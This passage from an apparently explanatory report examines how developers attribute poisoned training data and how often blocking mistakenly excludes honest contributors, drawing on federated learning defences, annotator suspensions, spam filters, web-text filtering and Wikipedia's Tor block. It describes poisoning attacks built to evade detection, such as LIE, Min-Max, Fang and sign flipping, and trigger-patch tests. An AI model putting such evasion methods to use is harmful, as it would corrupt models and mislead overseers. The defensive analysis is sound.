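Here r is a random number and Y = gʸ is the public key of a tracing committee, whose members each hold part of the secret y. After a confirmed fault, enough of them can together calculate S/Rʸ = gᵘ. All faults by the same participant produce the same value of gᵘ, so a public log can count them without naming anyone.

Once the number of faults reaches an agreed threshold, a second committee can use a separate secret key, k, to calculate (gᵘ)ᵏ. The organisation that registered the participant can then match this value to an entry in its private directory and look up the name. Requiring several faults partly protects a hospital that exceeded the limit by accident.

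To frame an honest participant, an attacker would have to create a fault that traces back to that participant's gᵘ. But each submission includes a proof that the sender knows u, which the attacker can't work out. Altering one of the participant's real submissions would fail because the proof also covers hashes of the messages to the two servers. Forging a fault record would require both servers' signatures. Mishra and colleagues prove that the chance of framing an honest participant is negligible under their assumptions.

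The two servers must follow the protocol and not work together, because otherwise they could sign a false record that an update had failed the length check. The registering organisation must also be honest, and attackers must not control too many committee members. The proof would not protect a hospital whose secret number had been stolen, because the thief could commit faults in its name.

A fault under VeilFL's rules is also different from poisoning. A hospital that trained on poisoned scans could send one update of normal length and commit no fault. A software bug that made an honest hospital submit two different updates in a round would count as a fault, even if the hospital's data were clean. Mishra and colleagues explicitly exclude from VeilFL's scope harmful updates within the length limit and attackers who register several identities. A developer can therefore use VeilFL to justify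 blocking a participant for repeatedly breaking the submission rules, but needs other evidence to accuse the participant of poisoning.

Sometimes a developer can exclude a misbehaving participant without learning its identity. Mishra and colleagues cite WhiteCloak, an earlier system that can do this. Exclusion stops further submissions, but without an identity the developer can't investigate whether the participant was malicious, careless or compromised.

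### What a fair attribution must show

Before blocking a source, a developer should establish that the source supplied the poisoned record, that nobody changed it on the way, and that the source knew about the poison or negligently failed to prevent it. The block should cover the smallest unit that explains the evidence, such as a record, an account or a domain.

In August 2025, a user of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, reported that the company's downloadable archives contained invented posts, in a Meta Stack Exchange thread titled *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*. Each archive that users checked had one fake question and one fake answer, with the same two record numbers. The posts did not exist on the live sites, which suggested that they came from whoever prepared the archives and not from the volunteers who write for the sites.

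The publisher's hashes can show whether anyone changed an archive in transit, but Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) reports that the company has quietly changed its official hashes when updating old archives. The volunteers who redistribute the archives therefore keep their own list of hashes. A developer who got the fake posts from one of these redistributed copies would be wrong to blame the person who uploaded it.

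The company's staff confirmed in the thread that they had deliberately added the posts as a watermark to discourage reuse. This establishes who was responsible, but it doesn't show that the company wanted to change how a model behaves, so the posts may not count as poisoned records.

Negligence is harder to judge, because it depends on what the source could reasonably have done. A publisher that knows about the danger of expired domains and could easily provide hashes has less excuse than the former owner of a small website. The developer may be at fault too. Two of the older datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied already had hashes, but nearly all the unofficial download tools ignored them.

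Existing blocklists differ in the unit they block. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) describes one that blocks entire domains, another that blocks subdomains and a third that blocks individual web addresses. For the Stack Exchange archives, two record numbers per site were enough to specify what to block. Blocking the company would have excluded the volunteers' genuine posts and the December 2025 archive, in which the volunteers had found no planted posts when they released it.

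Sometimes the smallest exclusion that is sufficient still covers a whole domain. If an attacker buys a domain, the developer has good reason to exclude every picture it supplies after the sale, including those that pass the developer's checks, because the attacker could have tampered with any of them. A vandal who edits one encyclopedia article doesn't control the rest of the site, so removing the affected version and blocking the vandal's account would be enough unless the developer finds further tampering.

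## How often are honest contributors blocked by mistake?

Annotation platforms don't appear to publish how many of the people they block are honest, so most available figures come from simulations of federated learning. In one comparison, the share of honest participants excluded at some point ranged from 5% to more than half, depending on the method.

### Why a second failure may not help

When few contributors are malicious, even a check with a 2% false positive rate will mostly block honest contributors. If 10 of 1,000 contributors are malicious and the check catches 90% of them, the developer will block 9 malicious contributors and about 20 honest ones. For nine in ten blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

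One remedy is to block only contributors who fail twice. This works well if an honest contributor's failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. For example, an annotator who misreads a question because the phone rang will probably pass the next check. The chance of failing both checks is then 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, so the developer would expect to block less than one honest contributor.

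A children's hospital whose scans look unusual today will still have unusual scans next month. Suppose 15 of the 990 honest contributors fail every time for reasons like this, and the others fail 0.5% of the time by chance. The first check flags about 20 honest contributors, and the second clears only five of them.

| Rule | Malicious contributors blocked | Honest contributors blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
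|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Two failures, all independent | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Two failures, 15 honest contributors always fail | 8.1 | 15 | 35% |

In the last case, requiring a third failure would make things slightly worse, because it would leave one more malicious contributor unblocked and still block all 15 honest ones. A different kind of check would help more, such as asking the hospital which patients it treats and having a radiologist look at some of the scans.

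Even independent failures add up if the developer never resets the count. With a monthly check and a 2% false positive rate, about 2.3% of honest contributors will fail at least twice within a year. That is 23 people out of 990, more than the developer would have blocked after a single check.

### How unusual data leads to exclusion

Many federated learning defences assume that honest participants send similar updates, which is often untrue when the data are non-IID (distributed differently across participants). *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that Krum, a well-known defence that selects the update closest to its neighbours, may then switch between groups of honest participants or choose a malicious update placed between them.

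In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) measured how many honest participants such defences exclude. They simulated 20 participants, four of them malicious, training a model together for 50 rounds on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine categories. They gave each participant a different mix of categories and tested five attacks.

Proof of Contribution Quality (PoCQ) has no central server. Each participant sends its update to between four and six others, called validators, who compare it with the other updates they hold. The model's weights are divided into four blocks. A validator rejects the update if the change in at least two blocks is more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it. Requiring two blocks gives some protection to honest participants with unusual data, which may affect only one block.

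The validator also calculates the cosine similarity between the update and the median direction. PoCQ rejects only updates that score below −0.1, so a hospital whose update is unrelated to the others, with a score near 0, still passes.

Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ with two earlier methods that judge updates by retraining. In VBFL, validators retrain each update on their own data and vote according to how accuracy changes. LBFL combines a shorter retraining test with the amount of data and training each participant reports, which other participants can't easily verify.

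The table adds up the results of the five attacks. It counts a participant as excluded if the method blocked it at any point in the 50 rounds.

| Method | Malicious participants excluded | Honest participants excluded | Share of exclusions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 67% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 32% |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 22% |

PoCQ excluded far fewer honest participants but missed more of the malicious ones. Of its exclusions, 67% were correct, but that share depends on one participant in five being malicious. If the same detection rates held for the 1,000 contributors in the earlier example, PoCQ would exclude four of the ten malicious contributors and about 50 honest ones, so only about 7% of its exclusions would be correct.

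The attacks caused few of the mistakes. With no malicious participants, PoCQ rejected 0.5% of honest updates, VBFL 10% and LBFL 81%. LBFL's model was 71.0% accurate in that test, compared with 77.6% for a model trained with no defence. Rejecting honest updates lowered LBFL's accuracy by more than most of the attacks lowered the undefended model's.

On the uneven data, VBFL and LBFL rejected almost every honest update at their published settings, and the model stopped improving. Abed and colleagues therefore used the most lenient settings at which each method could still train. In practice, both methods might wrongly reject even more updates than they did in these tests.

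False blocks can be hard to detect from accuracy alone. VBFL excluded six times as many honest participants as PoCQ, but its average accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points lower. The accuracy gap could be larger for the kinds of patients that the excluded hospitals treat.

### Permanent removal and temporary suspension

PoCQ permanently removes participants for violations that anyone can prove from public records, and temporarily suspends those whose updates merely look wrong.

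The public records consist of a hash of each update, the sizes of its four blocks, and every validator's vote with the numbers behind it. A participant is permanently excluded if its update doesn't match its published hash or block sizes, if it resubmits an old update or copies someone else's, or if it casts a vote that contradicts its own numbers.

Abed and colleagues' claim that an honest participant can't commit any of these violations seems too strong. A hospital that restored its computers from a backup might accidentally resend last month's update, and PoCQ would permanently remove the hospital.

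An update that fails the size or direction test only lowers the participant's reputation. Reputation starts at 0.5 and stays there for the first five rounds, when updates vary most. After that, PoCQ multiplies it by 0.9 each round, then adds 0.1 if the validators accepted the update or subtracts 0.1 if they rejected it. A participant whose reputation falls below 0.1 can't submit updates or vote for five rounds, then returns with its reputation reset to 0.5. Later suspensions last 10, 20 and 40 rounds.

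The researchers chose this arrangement because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A malicious participant that escapes suspension still has to pass the tests in every round, but the model permanently loses the data of any honest hospital that PoCQ removes.

A new participant is suspended after three rejections in a row, as its reputation drops from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215 and then 0.094. A participant with a perfect reputation is suspended after six. The highest rate of wrongly excluded updates in the tests with uneven data was 4.6%. At that rate, three independent failures in a row would happen about once in 10,000 tries, so chance probably doesn't explain all four honest suspensions. Those participants may have had a lasting problem, such as an unusual mix of images, or the attackers may have shifted the median against them.

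Although the suspensions are temporary, a hospital whose updates all failed would spend 35 of the 50 rounds suspended, and the model would learn nothing from it after the reputation scoring began. PoCQ lengthens the suspensions to deal with persistent attackers, but an honest hospital with unusual patients can fail the checks just as persistently.

PoCQ lets a participant challenge a vote against its update. The validator must then reveal the updates it used for comparison so that others can repeat the calculation. This exposes a validator who lied about the direction test. But if a hospital's update really did point away from the others, the repeated calculation will confirm the vote, and the hospital will lose the challenge and some more of its reputation.

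### Where PoCQ fails

PoCQ missed every malicious update in one of the five attacks, LIE ("a little is enough"). In this attack, the attackers take the average of the honest updates and shift it by an amount that stays within the normal range. In the tests with uneven data, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so a stricter direction test would have rejected honest hospitals first.

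PoCQ also caught only 5% of the malicious updates in the Min-Max attack and 7.5% in the Fang attack, both of which are designed to stay within the normal range. The researchers made all three attacks harder to stop by showing the attackers every honest update, which PoCQ wouldn't do in practice.

With only four attackers, LIE did little damage. The undefended model was 77.0% accurate under attack and 77.6% without it. But none of the tests involved a backdoor, which would not show up in these accuracy figures.

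PoCQ did much better against sign flipping, in which attackers reverse the direction of their updates, until the attackers made up half of the participants. When the number of attackers rose from eight to ten out of 20, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 13.2%, and the share of honest updates that PoCQ blocked rose from 11% to 96%. The attackers all pushed in the same direction, so ten of them were enough to move the median and make the honest participants the outliers. VBFL and LBFL also collapsed with ten attackers.

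Attackers who added random noise never caused this collapse, even when there were 11 of them, because their updates pointed in different directions and couldn't pull the median one way. PoCQ blocked almost all of their updates but fewer than 1% of the honest ones.

The researchers also tested bad-mouthing, in which validators voted against every update they received. With three, six or nine such validators among the 20 participants, PoCQ removed all of them and excluded no honest participants. Anyone could use the published block sizes to see that the votes were false, so it didn't matter how many validators cast them.

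A combined attack was more damaging. Six participants voted against everyone while four others sent poisoned updates using the Fang attack. PoCQ correctly removed all six false voters, which raised the poisoners' share of the active group from 20% to 29% (four of 14). It then suspended four honest participants and none of the poisoners, which raised that share to 40%. Accuracy fell to 67.7%.

False blocks can weaken a defence that relies on comparison with the majority, because losing each honest participant gives the remaining attackers more influence over what counts as normal. This makes further false blocks more likely. A developer could limit this effect by capping the number of participants suspended at one time, but the cap would also leave some attackers unblocked.

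All these results come from one dataset, one degree of unevenness and a simulation with 20 participants. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners, staff and record-keeping, which could produce more false positives than an uneven mix of tissue types.

### Other ways to allow for normal variation

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to learn what normal variation looks like before any attack begins. For the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server assumes that every participant is honest. It sorts their updates into two clusters by similarity, treats the larger, denser cluster as normal and calculates the average and spread of its similarity scores. In later rounds, it uses only updates whose scores are close enough to that average.

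GShield protected the model well in tests where attackers labelled one category of network traffic as another. On one dataset, with a quarter of the participants malicious and five safe rounds, the model correctly identified 77% of the targeted category. With the four other defences tested, it identified less than 1%.

The researchers report the model's performance but not how many honest participants GShield excluded, and its design could exclude some. During the safe rounds, the server always leaves out the smaller cluster, even though it assumes that nobody is malicious. If that cluster contains the children's hospitals, their updates won't help define what counts as normal, and GShield may keep rejecting them afterwards.

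The cutoff also affects how many honest updates are rejected. If scores follow a normal distribution and the server accepts the middle 95%, it will reject 5% of honest updates even when it has learned the distribution perfectly. With 25 honest participants in a round, that is more than one update per round on average. Leaving out an update for one round does little harm, but a developer who permanently blocked every participant whose update was rejected would soon lose many honest ones.

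A defence can instead compare a participant with its own past behaviour. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* describes a method that looks for participants whose loss stops improving or changes abruptly between rounds. It limits the damage suspicious participants can do without excluding them, so a false alarm does less harm. A hospital with unusual but stable data might be less likely to be flagged by this test than by a comparison with other hospitals. However, a new scanner or a sudden disease outbreak could still make it look suspicious. The researchers tested their method on handwritten digits, with attackers who manipulated the loss.

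*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) also found that defences based on inspecting updates mistake legitimate updates for malicious ones when the data are uneven. It proposes remote attestation, in which one computer proves to another what software it is running. This proof doesn't depend on whether a hospital's patients are typical. But genuine software can still train on poisoned records, so attestation can't replace checks on the data.

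Even methods that aim for fairness have not solved the problem. *FairMean* (2026) presents a defence against false labels that aims to make the model work about equally well for every honest participant. In tests with ten participants, two of them malicious, the defence gave the worst-off honest participant higher accuracy than competing methods did. The paper leaves accounting for harmless differences in data to future work.

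### Honest participants who test the server

Some honest participants may poison a few of their own records to check whether the server is cheating. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025) considers a server that secretly gives one participant a model built only from that participant's own updates. As the model memorises more of the participant's data, the server can more easily work out whose records that data contains.

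To check for this, a hospital can give some of its images false labels. If the server is honest, the other hospitals' updates will mostly cancel out the error. If the returned model still makes the same mistake, the server may be favouring the hospital's own update. The hospital can run a similar test with a small trigger patch.

El Mestari and colleagues warn that a server using a defence such as Krum may flag or exclude hospitals that test whether it is behaving properly, but they don't measure how often this happens. Hospitals can't announce the test in advance, because a dishonest server would then behave properly until the test was over.

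Such an exclusion isn't a simple error, because the server has found records that the hospital deliberately altered. But the hospital wasn't trying to harm the model, and in most of the tests it didn't. Accuracy barely changed when one participant in 20 ran a check. The largest lasting loss, about two percentage points, occurred when ten of the 20 each put false labels on 35% of the images in their rarest category.

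The researchers plan to look for test signals that stay within the normal variation of honest updates. That might protect the hospitals, but LIE attackers also keep their updates within that variation, so a server that accepts the hospitals' updates will probably accept the attackers' too.

Unusual data can also make a participant suspect an honest server. If a hospital's patients are unlike those at any other hospital, the other updates won't cancel out its test signal, and the returned model may look as if the server had favoured that hospital. The hospital could then leave the project over a false alarm, and the project would lose its data just as if it had blocked the hospital by mistake.

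### Annotators who lose their accounts

Reports about annotators describe individual suspensions and common complaints, but they don't establish how many suspensions are mistaken.

A high rejection rate doesn't show how often honest contributors are blocked by mistake. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers reviewed by hand every submission to a labelling task on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They approved 1,200 and rejected 1,163 (49.2%). They rejected work that didn't follow the instructions or was obviously dishonest, often because the annotator had given no meaningful explanation for a label.

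Many of these rejections were probably justified. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, while the average for all submissions was two minutes and 20 seconds, so the rejected ones must have averaged about one minute and 40 seconds. But some of the rejected annotators may have misunderstood the task.

When bad work is this common, a check with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate does much better. If 400 of 1,000 annotators are careless, it will flag 360 of them and 12 careful ones, so 97% of the flags will be correct. The same check could therefore be accurate enough for finding careless work but far too inaccurate for accusing people of poisoning.

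Annotators may learn little about why they were suspended. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, or for its competitors. One worker in India earned roughly $20 to $30 by comparing chatbot answers for about five hours a day over three days. Outlier then suspended the account and paid nothing, saying in an email that the worker had breached its policy. The worker asked for an explanation but didn't get a proper answer. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

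Five contractors at Handshake AI, another annotation company, described similar problems in Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay*. They learned they had been suspended when they tried to log in. The company told one of them that they had committed "one or more" of three violations: having discrepancies in their credentials, taking three to four times as long as expected, or working from outside the United States.

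A contractor can't easily respond to a list like that without knowing which item applies. The items also differ greatly in what they suggest about honesty, since false credentials may be fraud but slow work has many innocent explanations.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had enough training. More than half of those who worked to time estimates felt the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. About a third of respondents had a disability, but of the 42 who answered a question about workplace accommodations, only three had one. The groups recruited people through social media and worker networks, so the respondents may have been unhappier than data workers in general.

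These conditions would produce correlated failures. An annotator who needs more time because of a disability will exceed the limit on task after task, so a rule that allows one or two slow tasks would not protect them.

Other accounts suggest that the problem extends beyond a few people, though they come from workers' advocates. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work and Money* reports a workers' group's statement that MTurk had suddenly locked out at least dozens of people, some of whom couldn't access money they had already earned. The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* alleges that Outlier closed hundreds of accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. These numbers are of little use for estimating an error rate, because it isn't clear how many of these people had broken a rule or how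 many annotators kept their accounts.

Better numbers exist for ride-hailing drivers, who also depend on a platform for work. In a survey reported by Futurism, 85% of drivers who had lost their accounts said they had received no warning, and 15% said the company had given no reason. Customer complaints were the most common cause. The survey didn't measure how many of the drivers were innocent, and annotation companies may behave differently.

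Non-disclosure agreements also make it harder for annotators to contest a decision. GIZ (2026), Germany's international development agency, found that these agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy. Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, expects companies to have a documented appeal process and a clear way for workers to use it. To appeal, workers also need to know exactly what they are accused of so they can provide relevant evidence.

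### The platforms' side

Platforms have good reasons to suspend some accounts quickly. A login from an unexpected country may mean that a stranger has bought the account on the black market that AlgorithmWatch documented, but it may also mean that the annotator is visiting family. Platforms also have a reason to keep their explanations vague, because revealing exactly how they detected a problem could help the next account buyer avoid detection.

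Approval ratings don't reliably identify bad workers either. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinions on Reddit, used MTurk workers who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate. Several of the most prolific still labelled posts without reading them. According to the paper, many people who post tasks on MTurk hesitate to reject bad work because workers might retaliate with poor reviews. Some careless workers therefore keep excellent ratings, even though honest workers elsewhere lose their accounts.

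To solve this, they compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the seven other people who had labelled the same post. They classed workers who agreed less than 25% of the time as malicious, discarded their labels and had others redo the work. "Malicious" is a strong word for someone who labels posts without reading them, but the threshold is lenient, because a person choosing at random among the three possible labels would agree about a third of the time.

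Such a threshold should apply only after an annotator has labelled a minimum number of posts. An honest annotator who agrees with the majority 75% of the time has a 25% chance of falling below it after one post, but only a 0.4% chance after four, if the disagreements are independent. An annotator whose political views affect how they read every post could keep disagreeing with the majority for much longer.

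Closer monitoring could help platforms tell honest workers from fraudsters, but it also raises privacy concerns. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about Outlier's identity checks and monitoring of workers. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

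A platform could estimate its rate of false blocks by reviewing a random sample of suspended accounts. The reviewers should be new to each case and shouldn't know which check flagged the account. They should also review some accounts in good standing, mixed in with the others, so they don't assume everyone is guilty. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper but would probably give too low a figure, because a worker who is owed $20 and has no idea what they did wrong may never appeal.

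## What does removing contributors do to the diversity of the data?

Removing contributors harms diversity most when they have something in common. Suppose 100 honest hospitals train a model together, 95 with ordinary patients and five with unusual ones. A check wrongly blocks 1% of the ordinary hospitals and 20% of the unusual ones. Each group loses about one hospital on average, but for the unusual group that is a fifth of its data.

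The problem doesn't show in the overall false block rate, which is only about 2%, and it might not show in the model's average accuracy either. If all the hospitals have the same number of patients and accuracy at the unusual ones falls from 80% to 70%, the average falls by half a percentage point. If the errors are independent, there is also about a one in four chance that the check blocks at least two of the five unusual hospitals. And if only one of them treats a particular disease, blocking it removes everything the model could have learned about the disease.

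To notice this, a developer has to count false blocks separately for each kind of contributor. A single total, such as the four honest participants out of 80 that PoCQ excluded, doesn't show whether the blocked contributors had something in common.

### Measuring diversity

For labels, a common measure of diversity is entropy, which is higher when annotators' answers are more spread out:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

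Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i, and Σ adds the terms for all the labels. Suppose ten annotators judge a chatbot's reply. Five call it safe, three call it unsafe and two are unsure. The entropy is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three labels. It would be zero if everyone gave the same answer. If the developer removes the two annotators who were unsure, the entropy falls to 0.95 bits.

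Someone who clicks at random also raises entropy, so higher entropy isn't always better. A better test is whether the labels left after filtering match those of the honest annotators, but this requires knowing who was honest.

Coverage is the amount of data from each group, language or topic. A developer can compare coverage before and after a block, but should measure any loss as a share of each group's data, not only of the whole dataset. If one newspaper supplies 40% of the available text in a small language, blocking it over poisoned comments removes 40% of the text in that language, even though the whole dataset hardly shrinks.

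Accuracy on the worst-served group measures the harm to the people who depend on the model. Calculating it requires test data from every group, but a developer may have little from groups whose contributors it has blocked.

### Spam filters and dissenting annotators

*Balancing Quality and Variation* tested what common spam filters do to the range of annotators' opinions. The test required datasets that still contained the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 considered were usable. Some projects had never recorded who the spammers were, and others had lost the data.

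In one of the two datasets, DICES-350, 123 annotators each rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of the annotators as spammers. In the other, a survey, 207 MTurk workers answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and its creators marked 40 of the workers as spammers. In both cases the creators combined several kinds of evidence, such as attention tests and manual checks, but some of their judgements may still be wrong.

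The researchers compared three filters that look only at the labels:

- Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The filter averages each annotator's kappa with everyone else.
- CrowdTruth also scores agreement, but it penalises disagreement less when an item is ambiguous and gives more weight to the opinions of high-scoring annotators.
- MACE estimates how often each annotator gives the correct answer instead of following a personal spamming habit, such as always choosing "no".

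They ranked the annotators by each score and removed the lowest-scoring ones, first a few and then more. They also removed annotators at random.

A developer who removes nobody from DICES-350 classifies 85% of the annotators correctly, because 104 of the 123 were not spammers. Removing a spammer raises this figure, and removing an honest person lowers it by the same amount. A filter therefore beats doing nothing only if most of the people it removes are spammers. On DICES-350, Cohen's kappa and MACE beat doing nothing when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, but CrowdTruth soon did worse than doing nothing. In the MTurk survey, no filter beat doing nothing at any setting.

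The best results came from removing only 2% to 4% of annotators. In DICES-350, that is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain.

The filters distorted the data more as they removed more people. The researchers compared each item's average label after filtering with the average among people who had not been marked as spammers. In the MTurk survey, the two averages stayed close while the filters removed fewer than 5% of the workers, but the gap grew once they removed more. On DICES-350, the gap grew fastest with CrowdTruth. All three filters also tended to reduce the entropy of the labels, CrowdTruth most of all, while random removal did not.

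The filters seem to fail because real spammers don't behave as the filters' designers expected. Most of the spammers answered much like honest annotators. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave the same answer repeatedly, which made their answers less random than those of honest annotators.

Simple agreement can make a spammer look more reliable than an honest dissenter, so a filter that uses it can remove the dissenter first. Suppose 60% of honest annotators call each reply safe and 40% call it unsafe. A spammer who clicks "safe" every time without reading will agree with a randomly chosen honest annotator 60% of the time. An honest annotator whose answers vary in the same proportions will agree with another only 52% of the time, and one who often takes the minority view will agree even less.

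The researchers confirmed the pattern with simulated spammers. All three filters worked well when the spammers answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa did worse than not filtering. MACE identified everyone correctly in DICES-350 but failed in the MTurk survey. Most of the questions there had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always chose it looked highly competent.

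Two datasets are not enough to establish 5% as a general limit. Still, a developer who wants a range of opinions has good reason to remove very few people based on their labels alone. The researchers suggest also using test questions with known answers, the time people spend on a task, and how often their past work was accepted.

### Telling disagreement from spam

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a filter that allows different groups of annotators to have different correct answers. It extends MACE, which estimates a single correct label for each item, by estimating a separate label for each group, such as an age group or a gender. It assumes that attentive annotators give their group's label, while the others each follow their own spamming habit. It then estimates which group labels and reliability scores best explain all the answers.

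For example, suppose most older annotators call a message rude and most younger ones call it polite. NUTMEG can record both labels. If one older annotator calls the message polite, NUTMEG can use that person's other answers to estimate whether they were spamming.

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, about 30 of them in a minority group, and generated five labels for each of 500 items. Older methods recovered the majority's opinions well but became worse at recovering the minority's as the two groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of the opinions of both groups. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer relying on MACE could therefore mistake honest disagreement for poor work.

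The opinions of small groups are still hard to recover. In another simulation, NUTMEG recovered 92% of a minority's opinions from five labels per item when the group made up 30% of the annotators. When the group made up only 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. One reason is that five annotators chosen at random have a 59% chance of including nobody from a group that small. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend making sure that each group labels enough items, instead of just collecting more labels overall. False blocks could make the problem worse, because a group's shared opinion is harder to tell from noise when fewer of its members remain.

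Using NUTMEG also requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to, which may mean collecting personal information. Developers might instead group people by how they label, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this. In their tests on real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on MACE's labels or on everyone's unfiltered answers. For offensiveness ratings, the differences were not significant, perhaps because people's opinions did not differ between the demographic groups the researchers used.

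The simulated spammers answered at random, so these tests don't show how well NUTMEG handles people who always click the same answer. Coordinated poisoners might also defeat NUTMEG by all claiming to belong to the same small group, since their false labels could then look like that group's honest opinion.

### Removing websites and web text

A rule for filtering web pages can also affect some groups much more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web text whose creators had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of offensive or sexual terms. This removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

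The rule removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate because software estimated each page's dialect from its wording. African American English made up about 0.1% of pages before filtering, so a developer who looked only at the total would not have noticed the loss.

Many of the discarded pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual categories. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The rule filtered pages by their words rather than their source, but a developer who blocked every site with several flagged pages would probably extend the same bias to whole sites.

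*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes experiments that left out whole categories of sources before training language models. Models trained without PubMed, a collection of medical research, did worse on biomedical questions. But leaving out the general web crawl, which made up about 27% of the data, harmed performance on academic questions much more than leaving out the academic sources did. The researchers concluded that a varied mix of sources often helps more than sources closely matched to the task. The amount of text removed may also explain part of the effect. On average, models trained on all or nearly all of the data did best.

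More recent work suggests that developers can remove many websites without much effect on a model's general knowledge. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) studied sites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, which accounted for 8% of the text in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web pages. These sites had not supplied poison, but leaving them out affects the range of the data just as blocking them would.

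The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The average score across ten general tests was 42.5% with the sites and 42.8% without them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, the score was 42.6%.

One likely reason is that websites copy one another. Passages matching *New York Times* articles appeared in 0.35% of the documents before the sites were removed and in 0.27% afterwards. Such copies reduce both the harm of a mistaken block and the benefit of a justified one.

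The mix of topics hardly changed either, apart from a smaller share of news and science and a larger share of personal blogs. However, the models trained without the excluded sites were worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting deliberately altered facts.

Medical sites were harder to replace. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 100 billion more tokens after it had already trained on 1.6 trillion. Adding the excluded medical sites to this last stage raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news sites, or mathematics and science sites, gave no consistent benefit. The medical sites also didn't clearly help a model that had trained on much less text, so their value may depend on how much the model has already learned. The researchers don't know whether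 the results would hold for larger models.

These tests were in English, where many sites cover the same subjects. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models for many languages, describes a similar exclusion that removed more text from the English data than from the multilingual data. But a smaller loss can do more harm in a language with little text, especially if no other site has republished what the developer removed.

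### What Wikipedia lost by blocking Tor

A developer usually can't tell what blocked contributors would have supplied. Wikipedia's block on Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses, is an exception because some Tor users' edits got through. Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, found 11,363 such edits, made to English Wikipedia between 2007 and 2018.

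The researchers compared these edits with those made in the same months by three other groups. They measured how often other editors undid each group's work. They also had people rate a sample of edits without knowing who had made them.

| Editors | Article edits that others undid | Sampled edits rated as not damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41% | 70% |
| People without accounts | 30% | 72% |
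| New account holders making their first edit | 35% | 65% |
| Account holders with earlier edits | 5.5% | 93% |

Other editors undid Tor users' edits more often, but the raters judged these edits about as good as those of people with new accounts or none. Much of the difference came from arguments in which Tor users undid other people's edits, and those people usually restored them. Without these attempts, 64% of Tor edits survived, compared with 65% of first edits from new accounts. Suspicion of Tor may also have played a part. Of the 2,124 reversals that came with an explanation, 7.6% mentioned something connected with Tor use, such as proxies or bans.

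Tor users also wrote more about politics, technology and religion than the other groups and less about sport, possibly because people are more likely to want anonymity when they write about sensitive subjects. The block therefore changed the range of contributions as well as their number. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), a close reading of such contributions, reports that many of them fitted Wikipedia's norms.

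The Tor users who got past Wikipedia's block may not be typical of those it stopped. Some were probably casual users who happened to find a gap, while others may have been banned editors with a grudge. Tor users were also much more likely than other groups to break Wikipedia's rule against repeatedly undoing edits to the same page. About 30% of their edits were rated as damaging, so Wikipedia would need to check their work if it let them in. But it already checks edits by people without accounts, which were of similar quality.

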